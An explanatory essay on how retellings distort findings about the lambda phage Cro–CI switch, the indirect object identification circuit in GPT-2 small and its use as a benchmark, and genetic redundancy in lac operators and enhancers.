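This result doesn't show where Cro acts, because a newly arrived phage gets most of its CI from a different promoter, PRE. A third phage protein, CII, switches PRE on. *Switches in Bacteriophage Lambda Development* (Oppenheim, Kobiler and colleagues, 2005) reports that PRE yields 10 to 20 times as much CI as PRM does in an established lysogen. Polymerase starting at PR transcribes *cro* and then the gene for CII, which lies directly behind it. When Cro turns PR down, the cell therefore makes less CII, and so less CI, whatever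 happens at PRM.

The usual diagram of CI and Cro leaves out CII, although the outcome of an infection depends heavily on it. A single infecting phage usually makes too little CII for lysogeny, so the cell bursts, but two or more phages in the same cell make enough.

Phages without working Cro cannot follow the lytic path, so Cro is necessary for it. But knocking out *cro* removes both its effect on PRM and its effect on CII, so the reason Cro is necessary could be its action at PR, its action at PRM, or both.

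### Experiments that cast doubt on the textbook role

In 1999 John Little and colleagues replaced OR3 with a copy of OR1, which Cro binds less tightly. If repression of PRM through OR3 were crucial, this phage should have had difficulty leaving dormancy. But Oppenheim and colleagues report that the change only marginally affected induction, and that the phage still grew lytically.

Sine Svenningsen and colleagues went further in 2005. They compared prophages with and without *cro* and concluded that the gene might be unimportant for the switch from dormancy to the lytic state, although a phage still needs Cro to complete lytic growth. They proposed that Cro's main role during induction was to weakly repress PR and PL, a second lytic promoter on the far side of *cI*. They also stressed that CI can bend the DNA into a loop, which the simple diagram leaves out.

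Two of the four scientists on that study, Donald Court and Sankar Adhya, also co-wrote Oppenheim and colleagues' review, which appeared the same year and adopted the study's conclusion. The review described Cro's role in turning down PRM as "not critical but supplementary". On this view, Cro favours the lytic path mainly by lowering CII levels.

In 2004, Shota Atsumi and Little had already replaced Cro with the repressor from the lac operon and added binding sites for it. The altered phages could still grow lytically, form lysogens and undergo induction, so lambda doesn't need any property unique to Cro. But the substitute had its own binding sites and binding strength, so the experiment couldn't measure how much natural Cro contributes by repressing PRM.

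### Looping by CI

Lambda has a second set of binding sites, OL1 to OL3, beside PL and about 2,300 base pairs from OR. *Transcription-Factor-Mediated DNA Looping Probed by High-Resolution, Single-Molecule Imaging in Live E. coli Cells* (2013) describes how CI molecules at the two sets of sites can join into a group of eight and hold the DNA between them in a loop. The loop strengthens repression of the lytic promoters. When CI is plentiful, more of it binds to OL3 and OR3, which stabilises the loop and represses PRM.

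Early measurements of *cI* expression missed this effect because researchers had attached reporter genes to the OR region without OL. Bæk and colleagues kept the surrounding phage DNA and put the gene for a green fluorescent protein behind *cI*, so a cell's brightness showed how active PRM was. When they deleted OL, the cells became about two and a half times as bright. CI therefore keeps its own production well below the maximum in a normal lysogen.

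This affects how a lysogen responds to slight damage. When Bæk and colleagues gave lysogens doses of ultraviolet light that induced only a small fraction of them, brightness rose to as much as twice the normal level, but not in prophages without OL. If CI only stimulated PRM, a cell that lost some CI should make less of it. They inferred that losing a little CI opens the loop and frees PRM, so the cell makes more CI and the prophage stays dormant.

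Looping is now also part of the explanation of lambda's stability. Oppenheim and colleagues credit theoretical work, including *Stability Puzzles in Phage λ* (2002), with showing that the OR sites alone cannot account for this stability. Morelli, ten Wolde and Allen (2009) still called its origin unclear, though their simulation reproduced the very low rate of spontaneous induction. ROTEL's page now includes the loop, so the textbook version is up to date on this point.

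### Why the early experiments were hard to interpret

CI also binds to OR3, so changing that site to weaken Cro's binding usually changes CI's binding as well. Little's phage had a copy of OR1, the site that CI binds most tightly, in place of OR3. This made it harder for Cro to repress PRM and easier for CI to do so. The first effect should hinder induction, but the second could help it by reducing the amount of CI. A small overall effect could mean that Cro's action at OR3 is unimportant, or that the two effects roughly cancelled out.

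Early tests also used a heat-sensitive version of CI, which let researchers induce a prophage by warming the culture. But heat disables new CI as well as old. *Revisiting Bistability in the Lysis/Lysogeny Circuit of Bacteriophage Lambda* (Bednarz, Halliday and colleagues, 2014) used the same variant and estimated that only about 2% of it is active at 40°C. Even if a prophage without *cro* kept making CI at full speed at that temperature, about 98% of the new CI would be inactive. The prophage would leave dormancy anyway, and *cro* would appear not to matter. After ultraviolet damage, the cell can repair its DNA, and any new CI can then work normally. If Cro prevents new CI from restoring dormancy, a test that uses heat is poorly suited to detecting that effect.

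*Host responses influence on the induction of lambda prophage* (2008) found that heat and DNA damage set off different stress responses in the bacterium, so the two ways of inducing a prophage are not interchangeable.

Oppenheim and colleagues knew about the problem with OR3 and wrote that resolving it would require phages with OR3 mutations that weaken Cro binding without affecting CI binding or PRM activity. They expected such mutants to be hard to find because the binding sites for CI, Cro and the polymerase overlap there.

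### The mutations that separated Cro from CI

Two years later, *Cro's role in the CI–Cro bistable switch is critical for λ's transition* (Schubert, Dodd and colleagues, 2007) reported mutations that came close to this specification. The mutations strongly impaired Cro's repression of PRM but barely affected CI's regulation of the same promoter. The *cro* gene was intact, so Cro could still repress PR and lower CII.

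The mutations had little effect on lambda's behavior after infection, but they strongly inhibited the switch from dormancy to lytic development. Schubert and colleagues traced the problem to new CI. After ultraviolet light had inactivated the existing CI, PRM kept producing more unless Cro repressed it, and the new CI interfered with lytic development.

The difference between infection and induction makes sense given the source of CI. After infection, most CI comes from PRE, so losing control of PRM should matter little. In a prophage, however, CI from PRM maintains dormancy, and PRM is already active when the damage occurs.

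| Account | Predicted effect after infection | Predicted effect on induction |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook: Cro acts by repressing PRM | Large | Large |
| 2005 review: Cro acts mainly by lowering CII | Small | Small |
| Result in 2007 | Small | Large |

A student who gave up the textbook version for the 2005 review's account would have gained a correct prediction about infection but lost one about induction. Both accounts therefore contain a distortion, by the definition used for the lac operon. However, the review qualified its main conclusion by stating that Cro at OR3 might contribute to lytic growth after induction under certain conditions, and it identified the experiment that could settle the matter.

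The 2007 result also supports a weaker claim than the textbook one. The mutations strongly inhibited the transition rather than preventing it, and Schubert and colleagues concluded that the circuit "reinforces the commitment" to it. Many prophages may be able to leave dormancy without this reinforcement if the damage is severe enough, since RecA would keep destroying new CI.

Earlier accounts had Cro only repressing the lytic promoters, but Lee, Lewis and Adhya (2018), in *The Developmental Switch in Bacteriophage λ*, proposed that low levels of Cro first stimulate them. Adhya had worked on both the 2005 experiment and the 2005 review, and the new paper's subtitle, "A Critical Role of the Cro Protein", contrasts with the earlier description of Cro as "unimportant". The proposal is compatible with Schubert and colleagues' result, because Cro could stimulate the lytic promoters and repress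 PRM during the same induction. It also gives another reason to distrust experiments that remove *cro* altogether, since they would remove this stimulation too.

*Noncanonical amino acids as prophage inducers for protein regulation in bacteria-based delivery systems* (2025) reports that making lysogens overproduce normal Cro sent more prophages into the lytic cycle. This shows that extra Cro can trigger induction, but it doesn't establish which of Cro's effects is responsible or whether the amount in a normal cell would be enough.

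### How many stable states the switch has

Textbooks and research papers call the lambda switch bistable, meaning that a cell's history decides which of two states it stays in, as with the lac operon. The existence of a lysogenic and a lytic path doesn't prove bistability. Because the lytic path kills the cell, briefly leaving dormancy would be enough to start it, even if the cell had no second stable state.

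Bednarz and colleagues tested this in bacteria that carried the CI–Cro region without the rest of the phage, so that cells full of Cro survived. The cells made a red protein along with CI and a green one along with Cro. Temperature controlled how much of the heat-sensitive CI was active. If $x$ is the amount of active CI, $f(x)$ is the output of PRM at that amount, and $\mu$ is the fraction of CI that works at a given temperature, then at a steady state

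$$x = \mu f(x)$$

CI stimulates PRM, so $f(x)$ rises steeply before it levels off, and the equation can have two stable solutions for the same $\mu$. When CI is high, PRM stays active and keeps it high, and when CI is very low, Cro represses PRM and CI stays low.

One culture grew at 30°C, where the cells made CI, and another at 40°C, where they made Cro. Samples of both then grew at a range of temperatures for more than 15 generations. Over 90% of the cells from the 30°C culture stayed in the CI state at temperatures up to 36°C, and over 90% of those from the 40°C culture stayed in the Cro state even at 30°C. Between 30°C and 36°C, a cell's state therefore depended on the temperature at which it had grown before. This hysteresis is strong evidence of bistability.

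The match with their model was looser. Its central estimate put the bistable range at about 35.5 to 36.5°C, far narrower than the observed range, although the estimate's wide uncertainty included it. The model did better on timing, predicting both how long after a move to a higher temperature cells would start switching and how fast they would then switch.

An earlier single-cell study had found no hysteresis, which Bednarz and colleagues attribute to its construct lacking the *cro* gene. If they are right, Cro makes the second state stable, which agrees with Schubert and colleagues' finding that Cro reinforces the commitment to lysis. However, this comparison is between different laboratories and constructs, so it is weaker evidence than removing *cro* from one strain would be. Bednarz and colleagues also had to use heat-sensitive CI, and their construct lacked the OL sites. They respond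 that this CI variant is fully functional at 30 to 32°C, where they still saw both states, and that OL should change the level of CI in the lysogenic state but not the number of states.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *Cell fate potentials and switching kinetics uncovered in a classic bistable genetic switch*, looked at the same circuit on a shorter timescale and found four states. They counted individual new protein molecules by attaching a fluorescent marker that separated from each protein as the cell made it. The markers for CI went to the ends of the cell and those for Cro went towards the middle. Every five minutes they counted the spots and bleached them so that the next count included only new molecules. Some cells were making CI and some were making Cro, as expected, but others were making both or neither. Cells switching from CI to Cro production were most likely to pass through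 a period of making both.

A cell about to divide could have shown the same pattern if it had two copies of the circuit, each making a different protein. Fang and colleagues also found the four states in young cells with a single copy. But they made the five-minute counts at 36.5°C in a strain altered to produce less Cro, conditions they chose because so many of the cells contained both proteins. They suggest that CI and Cro bind to the DNA and leave it slowly when the proteins are scarce. All the sites can then stay occupied for a while, which stops both promoters, or stay empty long enough for both to work.

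The findings of two states and four states are compatible because the studies counted different things. Bednarz and colleagues counted states that persisted in a population for many generations, while Fang and colleagues counted states by which proteins a cell was producing at a given moment. The state with neither protein lasted only about 20 minutes. Fang and colleagues describe the extra states as potential cell fates, but their construct lacked most of the phage, so the experiment could not show whether a real infected cell would behave differently in them.

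### Which version people now repeat

More recent summaries disagree about what Cro does. *Role of bacteriophages in shaping gut microbial community* (2024) calls Cro essential for prophage induction, without qualification. *Prophage identification and molecular analysis in the genomes of Pseudomonas aeruginosa strains* (2023) follows Oppenheim and colleagues' review in saying that Cro promotes the lytic path by lowering CII, but for induction it mentions only the destruction of CI. A reader of the 2024 paper would correctly expect Schubert and colleagues' mutations to hinder induction. The 2023 paper correctly implies that the mutations have little effect after infection, but it gives no reason to expect the problem with induction, which Schubert and colleagues had found 16 years earlier.

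## The indirect object identification circuit and how it has been retold

Some retellings of the lambda switch are wrong because they drop the conditions attached to a result. The same has happened to the best-known circuit in a language model, the indirect object identification circuit, which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) traced in GPT-2 small. *Interpretability in the Wild*, their paper, reports several results that a reader of the usual summary would predict wrongly.

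### The task and the method

Indirect object identification, or IOI, is the task of completing a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store ..." with "Mary". John is the subject, and Mary is the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. Wang and colleagues at Redwood Research chose the task because it uses natural language but a simple rule solves it: give the name that isn't the subject of the last clause.

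The researchers generated prompts from 15 templates. In one of them, two people go somewhere after lunch, and one then gives the other an object. Either name could come first. They filled in the names from a list of 100 and the places and objects from a short list. Over 100,000 prompts, the right name's logit was on average 3.56 higher than the wrong name's, and it was the higher of the two 99.3% of the time. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports an accuracy of about 80% for the same model. The two figures are compatible if the lower one counts only prompts where the right name also beat every other word.

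Wang and colleagues developed path patching, a narrower form of activation patching, to find the heads that matter. Ordinary patching changes a head's output for everything later in the model, while path patching changes it for one chosen destination and holds the other heads at their original values. This measures the head's direct effect on that destination. The replacement values came from prompts with the same grammar but three unrelated names, and so no obvious answer, such as "When Tom and Anna went to the store, Sarah gave a drink to".

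The team worked backwards from the logits, looking first for heads that directly changed the logit difference, then for earlier heads that changed what those heads did, and so on. The resulting circuit contains 26 of the model's 144 heads. They also give its size as 1.1%, which counts each head separately at every position in the sentence. In the usual notation, 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9, with both numbered from zero.

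| Class | Heads | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Previous token | 2.2, 4.11 | Record which token came just before |
| Duplicate token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | Attend from a repeated name to its first appearance |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | Attend from a repeated name to the token after its first appearance |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | Turn the name movers' attention away from the subject |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | Raise the logit of the name they attend to |
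| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | Help to supply the name when the name movers are knocked out |

### One sentence through the circuit

In the sentence about Mary and John, the work happens at three positions: "went", the second "John" and the final "to".

1. At "went", the previous token heads record that the word before it was "John".
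2. At the second "John", the duplicate token heads attend to the first "John". The induction heads attend to "went", which they find by using the record from step 1. Both classes write down where the first "John" is.
3. At "to", the S-inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and pick up this information.
4. The S-inhibition heads change the name movers' queries. A head's attention depends on how well a query from the current position matches keys from earlier positions, so this change lowers the name movers' attention to "John" and leaves more for "Mary".
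5. The name movers raise the logit of "Mary". The negative name movers also attend to "Mary", but they lower its logit.

The information in step 4 has two parts: which name to avoid and which position to avoid. Wang and colleagues separated them by patching in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from altered sentences. The outputs from "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" still identify John as the name to avoid. But they point to the first name in the sentence, which is "Mary" in the original prompt. Patches of this kind took the average logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model now preferred "John". Over six such combinations, the logit difference $D$ was roughly

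$$D \approx 2.31\,P + 0.99\,T$$

$P$ is 1 if the position is right and −1 if it points to the other name. $T$ is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the other name. The fit is approximate (it gives −1.32 for the example above), but position clearly has a larger effect than the name itself.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit in three ways. To test faithfulness, they replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with that head's average output over the prompts containing three unrelated names. The logit difference fell from 3.56 to 3.10, so the circuit kept 87% of the model's performance. Unlike Mueller and colleagues, they did not subtract the score of an empty circuit. They left every MLP block running throughout, so the 87% is the performance of the 26 heads and all the model's MLP blocks together.

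A simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers, did better on this test. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the model's. Wang and colleagues used it as a baseline to show that faithfulness alone is not enough.

Completeness asks whether the circuit contains all the parts that the model uses for the task. When either of two parts can do the job, a circuit with only one of them still gets a perfect faithfulness score. The omission shows up once that part is knocked out, because the proposed circuit then fails while the full model still works. Completeness therefore requires the circuit $C$ and the model $M$ to stay close whichever set $K$ of the circuit's heads is missing from both:

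$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)| \text{ is small for every } K \subseteq C$$

$F$ is the average logit difference. Twenty-six heads have about 67 million subsets, so the team sampled them. When they removed random sets or whole classes of heads, the gap stayed small for the 26-head circuit but not for the 13-head one. They then searched for sets with large gaps by adding heads to $K$ one at a time, choosing heads that widened the gap. This search found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference. One set contained heads 9.6, 9.9, 5.5, 5.8 and 2.2, a mixture of three classes with no obvious interpretation. The 26-head circuit did about as badly on this search as the 13-head one.

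A circuit is minimal if every head in it is needed. A head passes this test if removing it changes the circuit's logit difference with some set of other heads already removed. All 26 heads passed, some narrowly. For the backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, the circuit's logit difference changed from 0.45 to 0.41, a change equal to just over 1% of the model's logit difference.

The negative name movers passed because the circuit does better without them. Removing both raised its logit difference to 4.07, higher than that of the full model. Wang and colleagues speculated that these heads hedge the model's predictions so that its training loss is lower when it is wrong. Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025), in *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, later fine-tuned GPT-2 small on IOI sentences. The negative heads grew stronger, even as the average logit difference rose to 26.8. If these heads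 were just a flaw, one would expect training on the task to weaken them.

### What the original paper left open

*Interpretability in the Wild* states in its introduction that the circuit "fails to pass the most challenging tests", and it lists other gaps. The team could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. They skipped some checks on the duplicate token and induction heads for lack of time. They called heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9 "fuzzy" members of their classes because the heads' attention was less clear-cut. They also chose the cut-off for backup heads arbitrarily.

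"Interpretability in the Wild" also left the MLP blocks for later work. Knocking out any single block after the first did little harm, but knocking out all of these together brought the logit difference down to −1.1, so the attention heads cannot do the task alone.

Wang and colleagues used the circuit to make a prediction. If the model finds the subject by detecting a repeated name, then repeating the other name as well should confuse it. They added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the one in which John gives something away, so that both names appeared twice. The model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the extra sentence and 0.4% when the extra sentence was about John. The prediction was right, but they conceded that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit, and that they did not fully understand what the model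 does with them.

They did hope that the findings would apply more widely. They compared detailed studies of a single task to "model organisms in biology", which lead to discoveries that hold beyond one species. But they presented this wider relevance as a reason to do such studies, not as something they had shown.

### A larger model and a second task

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) was the first substantial test of that hope. It repeated the analysis in GPT-2 Medium and found all the components that Wang and colleagues had described.

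The negative heads worked differently in GPT-2 Medium, though. In GPT-2 small, these heads lowered the logit of the correct name. GPT-2 Medium had a single active negative head, 19.1, which attended only to the second mention of the subject and lowered that name's logit. This helped the model choose the correct name, and the head contributed more to the logit difference than any other.

Merullo and colleagues then examined a task with different wording and grammar, in which the prompt lists three objects with their colours and asks for the colour of one. Of the 32 heads in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) were in the top 2% for both. The main difference was in how the model picked a word to copy. In IOI, three inhibition heads steer the mover heads away from the repeated name, while in the colour task three other heads steer them towards the right colour.

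GPT-2 Medium got only 49.6% of the colour questions right. Its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to act as they do in IOI, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and the later heads responded as expected from the IOI circuit. This is stronger evidence of shared machinery than the 78% overlap, which depends on the 2% cut-off. The researchers acknowledge that they have no exact way to measure overlap.

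### The three-step summary

The short version of the circuit comes from the original paper, in which Wang and colleagues wrote that three steps are enough for the task: find all the names, remove any that appear twice, and output the one that remains. They matched these steps to three "major" classes of heads (duplicate token, S-inhibition and name mover heads) and then described the other four classes.

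In their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) give the same three steps and three classes. They write that researchers could "causally describe the full circuit", with the task divided among 26 heads. They do not mention the negative or backup heads, the 87% or the failed completeness test. Their example sentence for the task has three names, although the original templates have only two.

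Wang and colleagues claimed only that 26 attention heads complete "the bulk of this task" in one small model, on sentences of a particular form. More confident retellings lead readers to make wrong predictions about experiments that the original paper had already reported.

| Experiment | Expected from the three-step version | Result in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Remove heads 10.7 and 11.10 from the circuit | Performance falls | Logit difference rises to 4.07 |
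| Knock out the three name movers in the full model | The model can no longer supply the name | Logit difference falls by 5% |
| Repeat both names | No name is left to output | The model still prefers the right name 77% of the time |

The first two rows make the three-step version a distortion when someone presents it as the full circuit, because a full account should predict what happens when parts of the circuit are removed. The third row is less clear, because Wang and colleagues' main prompts never repeated both names. A reader could find the errors here by going back to the original paper, whereas it took new experiments to show that the textbook account of glucose in the lac operon was wrong.

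Some retellings keep more of the detail. Chhabra and colleagues describe all seven classes and report the 87%. They needed the detail because they were studying how each class changes during training.

### From explanation to answer key

In 2023 the circuit also became a standard for judging other methods. In *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues introduced ACDC, an algorithm that starts at a model's output and works backwards, deleting each connection whose removal barely changes the result. (Arthur Conmy had also worked on the IOI paper.) To test it, they counted how many of the connections listed in "canonical" circuits from earlier work, including IOI, each method found and how many unlisted ones it included, though they called their measures "imperfect".

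Later papers show more confidence in the IOI circuit as a standard for scoring new methods. O'Neill and Bui (2024), in *Sparse Autoencoders Enable Scalable and Reliable Circuit Identification in Language Models*, score their method on how well it recovers "ground-truth circuits", including IOI. *IBCircuit* (2026) marks each component as right or wrong by whether it belongs to the "canonical circuit". *S^3martCirc* (2026) credits Wang and colleagues with having "verified a ground-truth circuit", and argues that recovering more of this circuit makes a method more credible on tasks where no ground-truth circuit is known.

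Researchers have literal ground truth for a circuit when they build it themselves, which they can do by compiling a program into a small transformer with a tool called Tracr. Conmy and colleagues also tested ACDC on two such models. The IOI circuit was not built this way, and the evidence for it consists of tests that it partly failed.

Researchers disagree about which heads belong in the answer key. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, compares its results with a "canonical IOI taxonomy" of six classes that omits the negative name movers. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) also uses six classes, but it keeps the negative name movers and omits the backup name movers, which leaves 18 heads. Its list includes the three "fuzzy" heads but doesn't label them as fuzzy.

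An invented example shows how much the choice of reference list matters. Suppose a method selects 18 of the 26 heads in the original circuit, missing only the eight backups, and also selects 12 other heads. Those same 30 heads would include 69% of the original circuit, all 18 heads on Haklay and colleagues' list, and 16 of the 24 heads (67%) in the *CircuitKIT* classes.

The backup heads are a particular problem for scoring. In *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out that these heads show a significant effect only when the heads they stand in for are ablated. Wang and colleagues found them by knocking out a group of heads chosen based on a hypothesis, which is no longer standard practice. A method that patches one head at a time will tend to miss the backup heads and score lower as a result, even though it measures the intact model correctly.

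Direct measurements are also evidence against the key. *InterpBench* (2024) measured the effect of each component on 10,000 IOI prompts and found that some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside it. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) found prompts from the original task on which the circuit's output differed greatly from the model's. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), different combinations of search method and performance measure found different parts of the circuit, and none found all of it.

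Sawant and Krejčí write that ACDC rediscovered "complete circuits" for IOI and another task. Conmy and colleagues did describe their results as rediscovering the circuits, but for the IOI example they illustrate, they specifically claim that every head ACDC found belonged to Wang and colleagues' circuit. ACDC could still have missed other heads in that circuit, and O'Neill and Bui report that earlier algorithms struggled to find the negative name movers.

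The benchmark is still useful. If a method can't find the name movers or the S-inhibition heads, something is probably wrong with it. But the difference between recovering 70% and 80% of the list may be due more to the list than to the methods.

### Reciting the circuit from memory

Language models have now learned the circuit from the literature. Haklay and colleagues built an agent on Claude Opus 4.1 that ran experiments on the heads of known circuits and described what each head did. GPT-5 then judged whether the descriptions matched those of the human researchers. The agent did fairly well, so the team tested whether each model could already describe the IOI circuit from memory, without experiments or web access.

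Claude's printed answer closely follows the textbook version. It correctly lists all the name movers, S-inhibition heads and induction heads. It wrongly lists 1.4 and 2.2 as duplicate token heads; 1.4 isn't in the circuit, and 2.2 is a previous token head. It leaves out the negative and backup name movers.

GPT-5 named ten heads, nine of which are in the circuit, but it got much of the rest wrong:

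| GPT-5's account | Original paper |
|---|---|
| The work came from Anthropic | It came from Redwood Research |
| The S-inhibition heads are 7.6 and 7.9 | They are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10 |
| Heads 0.1 and 0.10 are previous token heads | They are duplicate token heads |
| The circuit finds the subject from syntax, such as which name is near the verb | It finds the subject by detecting a repeated name |
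| The S-inhibition heads lower the subject's logit themselves | They redirect the name movers' attention |
| Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the wrong name | It lowers the logit of the right name |

The error in the fourth row is the most serious, because even the shortest summaries centre on detecting the repeated name. Someone who believed GPT-5's account would not expect a second mention of Mary to cause trouble. In the last row, GPT-5 describes a head that works against the correct answer as one that supports it. Its description of 10.7 would fit head 19.1 in GPT-2 Medium, though we can't tell from its response whether it confused the two.

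The error about S-inhibition may have a simpler source. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* describes these heads as "responsible for suppressing the wrong one", meaning the wrong name. That is true of their overall effect, but readers could easily take it to mean that the heads act directly on that name's logit.

These are single answers from two models released in 2025, and newer models may remember the circuit better. Better recall would make the circuit less useful for testing research agents, since an agent could give the published answer without discovering anything. Haklay and colleagues tried to measure how much their agent relied on memory by mixing scrambled data into its experimental results. Moderate amounts of scrambled data hardly changed its accuracy, which could mean that it was remembering the answer or that it could still make out the real pattern. Accuracy fell sharply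 when more than about 70% of the mixture was scrambled, so memory alone could not have produced the agent's results.

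## Parts that can be removed without much effect

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name mover heads in GPT-2 small, the logit difference fell by only 5%, even though these heads supply the name in the intact model. Geneticists have seen similar results for decades. They have found several reasons why removing a part may change little, and they have experiments that help tell those reasons apart.

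### Redundancy, degeneracy and compensation

A system has redundancy when more than one part can do the same job, so losing one has little effect. Degeneracy is redundancy among parts that differ in structure and may also do different jobs elsewhere. Gerald Edelman and Joseph Gally drew attention to degeneracy in *Degeneracy and complexity in biological systems* (2001), and used "redundancy" only for identical parts. Compensation occurs when removing one part causes other parts to change in a way that restores the function.

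Suppose someone is reading by two identical lamps. If one fails and the other still gives enough light, this is called redundancy. If the second source of light is instead a fireplace, which also heats the room, this is called degeneracy. If the second lamp was off and a sensor turns it on when the first one fails, this is called compensation.

Removing one part cannot tell these cases apart, or distinguish them from a part that does nothing. Doing so requires removing both parts together, and also measuring the other part when only one is removed.

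| Part A | Remove A | Remove A and B | Activity of B once A is gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does nothing for the job | No effect | Same as removing B alone | Unchanged |
| Is redundant with B | Little effect | Large effect | Unchanged |
| Is compensated for by B | Little effect | Large effect | Higher than before |

None of these experiments identifies degeneracy. To identify it, researchers have to compare how the parts are built and remove each one in other settings, where only one of them may matter.

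### Three operators for one repressor

The lac operon has three operators, but the textbook diagram shows only one, O1. O2 lies about 390 base pairs from O1, inside *lacZ*, and O3 lies about 90 base pairs from O1 on the other side, at the end of *lacI*. *From adjacent activation in Escherichia coli and DNA cyclization to eukaryotic enhancers* (Amouyal, 2014) reports that biologists in 1984 still regarded O2 and O3 as leftovers from evolution.

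Oehler and colleagues (1990) destroyed different combinations of the operators in the bacterial chromosome and measured the remaining repression of β-galactosidase. With all three operators intact, repression was 1,300-fold. Destroying either O2 or O3 weakened it only two- to threefold (BioNumbers, *Decrease of repression of lac transcription in absence of one 'pseudo operator'*). With O1 alone, repression was 18-fold (BioNumbers, *Increase in repression of lac transcription by operator O1*).

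Losing both O2 and O3 weakened repression by a factor of about 72, from 1,300-fold to 18-fold. If the two losses were independent, their effects would multiply, and the factor would be only four to nine. The effect of losing O3 depends on O2: it weakens repression by a factor of two or three when O2 is present, but by a factor of 24 to 36 when O2 is already gone. In the latter case, repression falls from somewhere between roughly 430- and 650-fold down to 18-fold.

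Either O2 or O3 can help because the repressor has two halves, each of which can bind an operator. When one half binds O1 and the other binds O2 or O3, the DNA between them forms a loop. This is redundancy, although it isn't perfectly distinct from compensation here. A repressor on O1 can loop to only one partner at a time, so if O3 is removed, it can pair with O2 more often. The cell doesn't need to make anything new or detect any damage.

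O2 and O3 may also be degenerate. Amouyal proposes that the loop between O1 and O3 also limits how much repressor the cell makes from *lacI*, though this function is still hypothetical.

Researchers missed the extra operators partly because many experiments used mutants that make 10 or 100 times as much repressor as a normal cell, which has only about ten copies. The excess was meant to ensure that the repressor would occupy any distant site that mattered. But with so much repressor, each operator gets one of its own and the loops do not form, so the contribution of O2 and O3 almost vanishes. An earlier group had found genetic signs that the second operator played a weak part, but did not publish the data because another group could not reproduce them.

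### Enhancers that look dispensable

Animals also control genes through enhancers, stretches of DNA that bind activators and can raise a gene's transcription from far away. *Shadow Enhancers as a Source of Evolutionary Novelty* (Hong, Hendrix and Levine, 2008) described developmental genes with one enhancer nearby and another, called a "shadow" enhancer, 10,000 to 20,000 base pairs away. In its two examples from the fruit fly, the distant enhancer bound the same proteins as the near one and drove a similar pattern of expression. These examples show that two enhancers can do the same job, but not what happens to the fly when one is missing.

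Frankel, Davis and colleagues tested this in *Phenotypic robustness conferred by apparently redundant transcriptional enhancers* (2010) with *shavenbaby*, a gene that controls the tiny hairs on a fly larva. They deleted two of the five known enhancers for these hairs. At 25°C, the best temperature for the embryos, the larvae had only slightly fewer hairs. At 17°C and 32°C, near the limits of what the embryos survive, they had many fewer. Larvae with all five enhancers had similar numbers of hairs at all three temperatures.

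The deletion removed 32,000 base pairs, so something other than the enhancers could have been responsible. To check, the team inserted a copy of *shavenbaby*, controlled by one of the deleted enhancers, into a different chromosome. This completely restored the hairs in the region where that enhancer is most active, but did little elsewhere. The team also tested a genetic stress instead of a thermal one by removing one of the two copies of *wingless*, another gene needed for the hairs. At 25°C, this caused a large loss of hairs only in larvae without the two enhancers.

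Tsai, Alves and Crocker (2019), in *Multi-enhancer transcriptional hubs confer phenotypic robustness*, later deleted a redundant *shavenbaby* enhancer and again found fewer hairs at high temperature. The gene's output was lower, and there was less Ubx, a protein that activates these enhancers, concentrated around the gene. Tsai et al. suggest that enhancers gather such proteins into a shared local supply, which protects the gene's output when the proteins are scarce.

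These enhancers are degenerate as well as redundant. *Shadow enhancers can suppress input transcription factor noise through distinct regulatory logic* notes that *shavenbaby*'s shadow enhancers are all also active in other tissues or at other times. Each may therefore have its own function that counting larval hairs would not reveal.

The gene *snail*, which the embryo needs when it first folds into layers, follows a similar pattern. *Shadow Enhancers Foster Robustness of Drosophila Gastrulation* identified its shadow enhancer, and *Shadow enhancers mediate trade-offs between transcriptional noise and fidelity* reports that deleting this enhancer disrupts development at high temperatures but not at ideal ones. A later study found that *snail*'s two enhancers have separate roles even under normal conditions. In the review *Shadow enhancers*, Barolo points out that any report of a redundant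 enhancer may have missed the stress or measurement that would reveal its role, which makes true redundancy "essentially unprovable".

### Limbs with a safety margin

Osterwalder, Barozzi and colleagues (2018) compared single and double enhancer deletions in mice in *Enhancer redundancy provides phenotypic robustness in mammalian development*. They deleted ten enhancers one at a time, all active in the developing limb and near genes needed for limb development. None of these deletions caused a visible limb defect. They then deleted three pairs of enhancers, with both enhancers in a pair near the same gene, and two of the three double deletions caused defects. Mice missing both enhancers near *Gli3* grew an extra digit on each forelimb, and mice missing both enhancers near *Shox2* had a shortened region of bone in the thigh.

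The team also checked whether the remaining enhancers compensated for the single deletions by becoming more active. Active enhancers carry a chemical mark, and the team found no obvious change in this mark outside the deleted enhancers. The remaining enhancers apparently did not become more active, though the test might have missed a small change.

Their explanation is that the enhancers' effects add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a normal limb needs 60 units of a gene's product, that two enhancers supply 30 units each, and that other enhancers supply 40. Removing either of the two leaves 70 units and a normal limb. Removing both leaves 40 and a defect. Each enhancer contributes to the total, but the limb's shape changes only if the total falls below 60.

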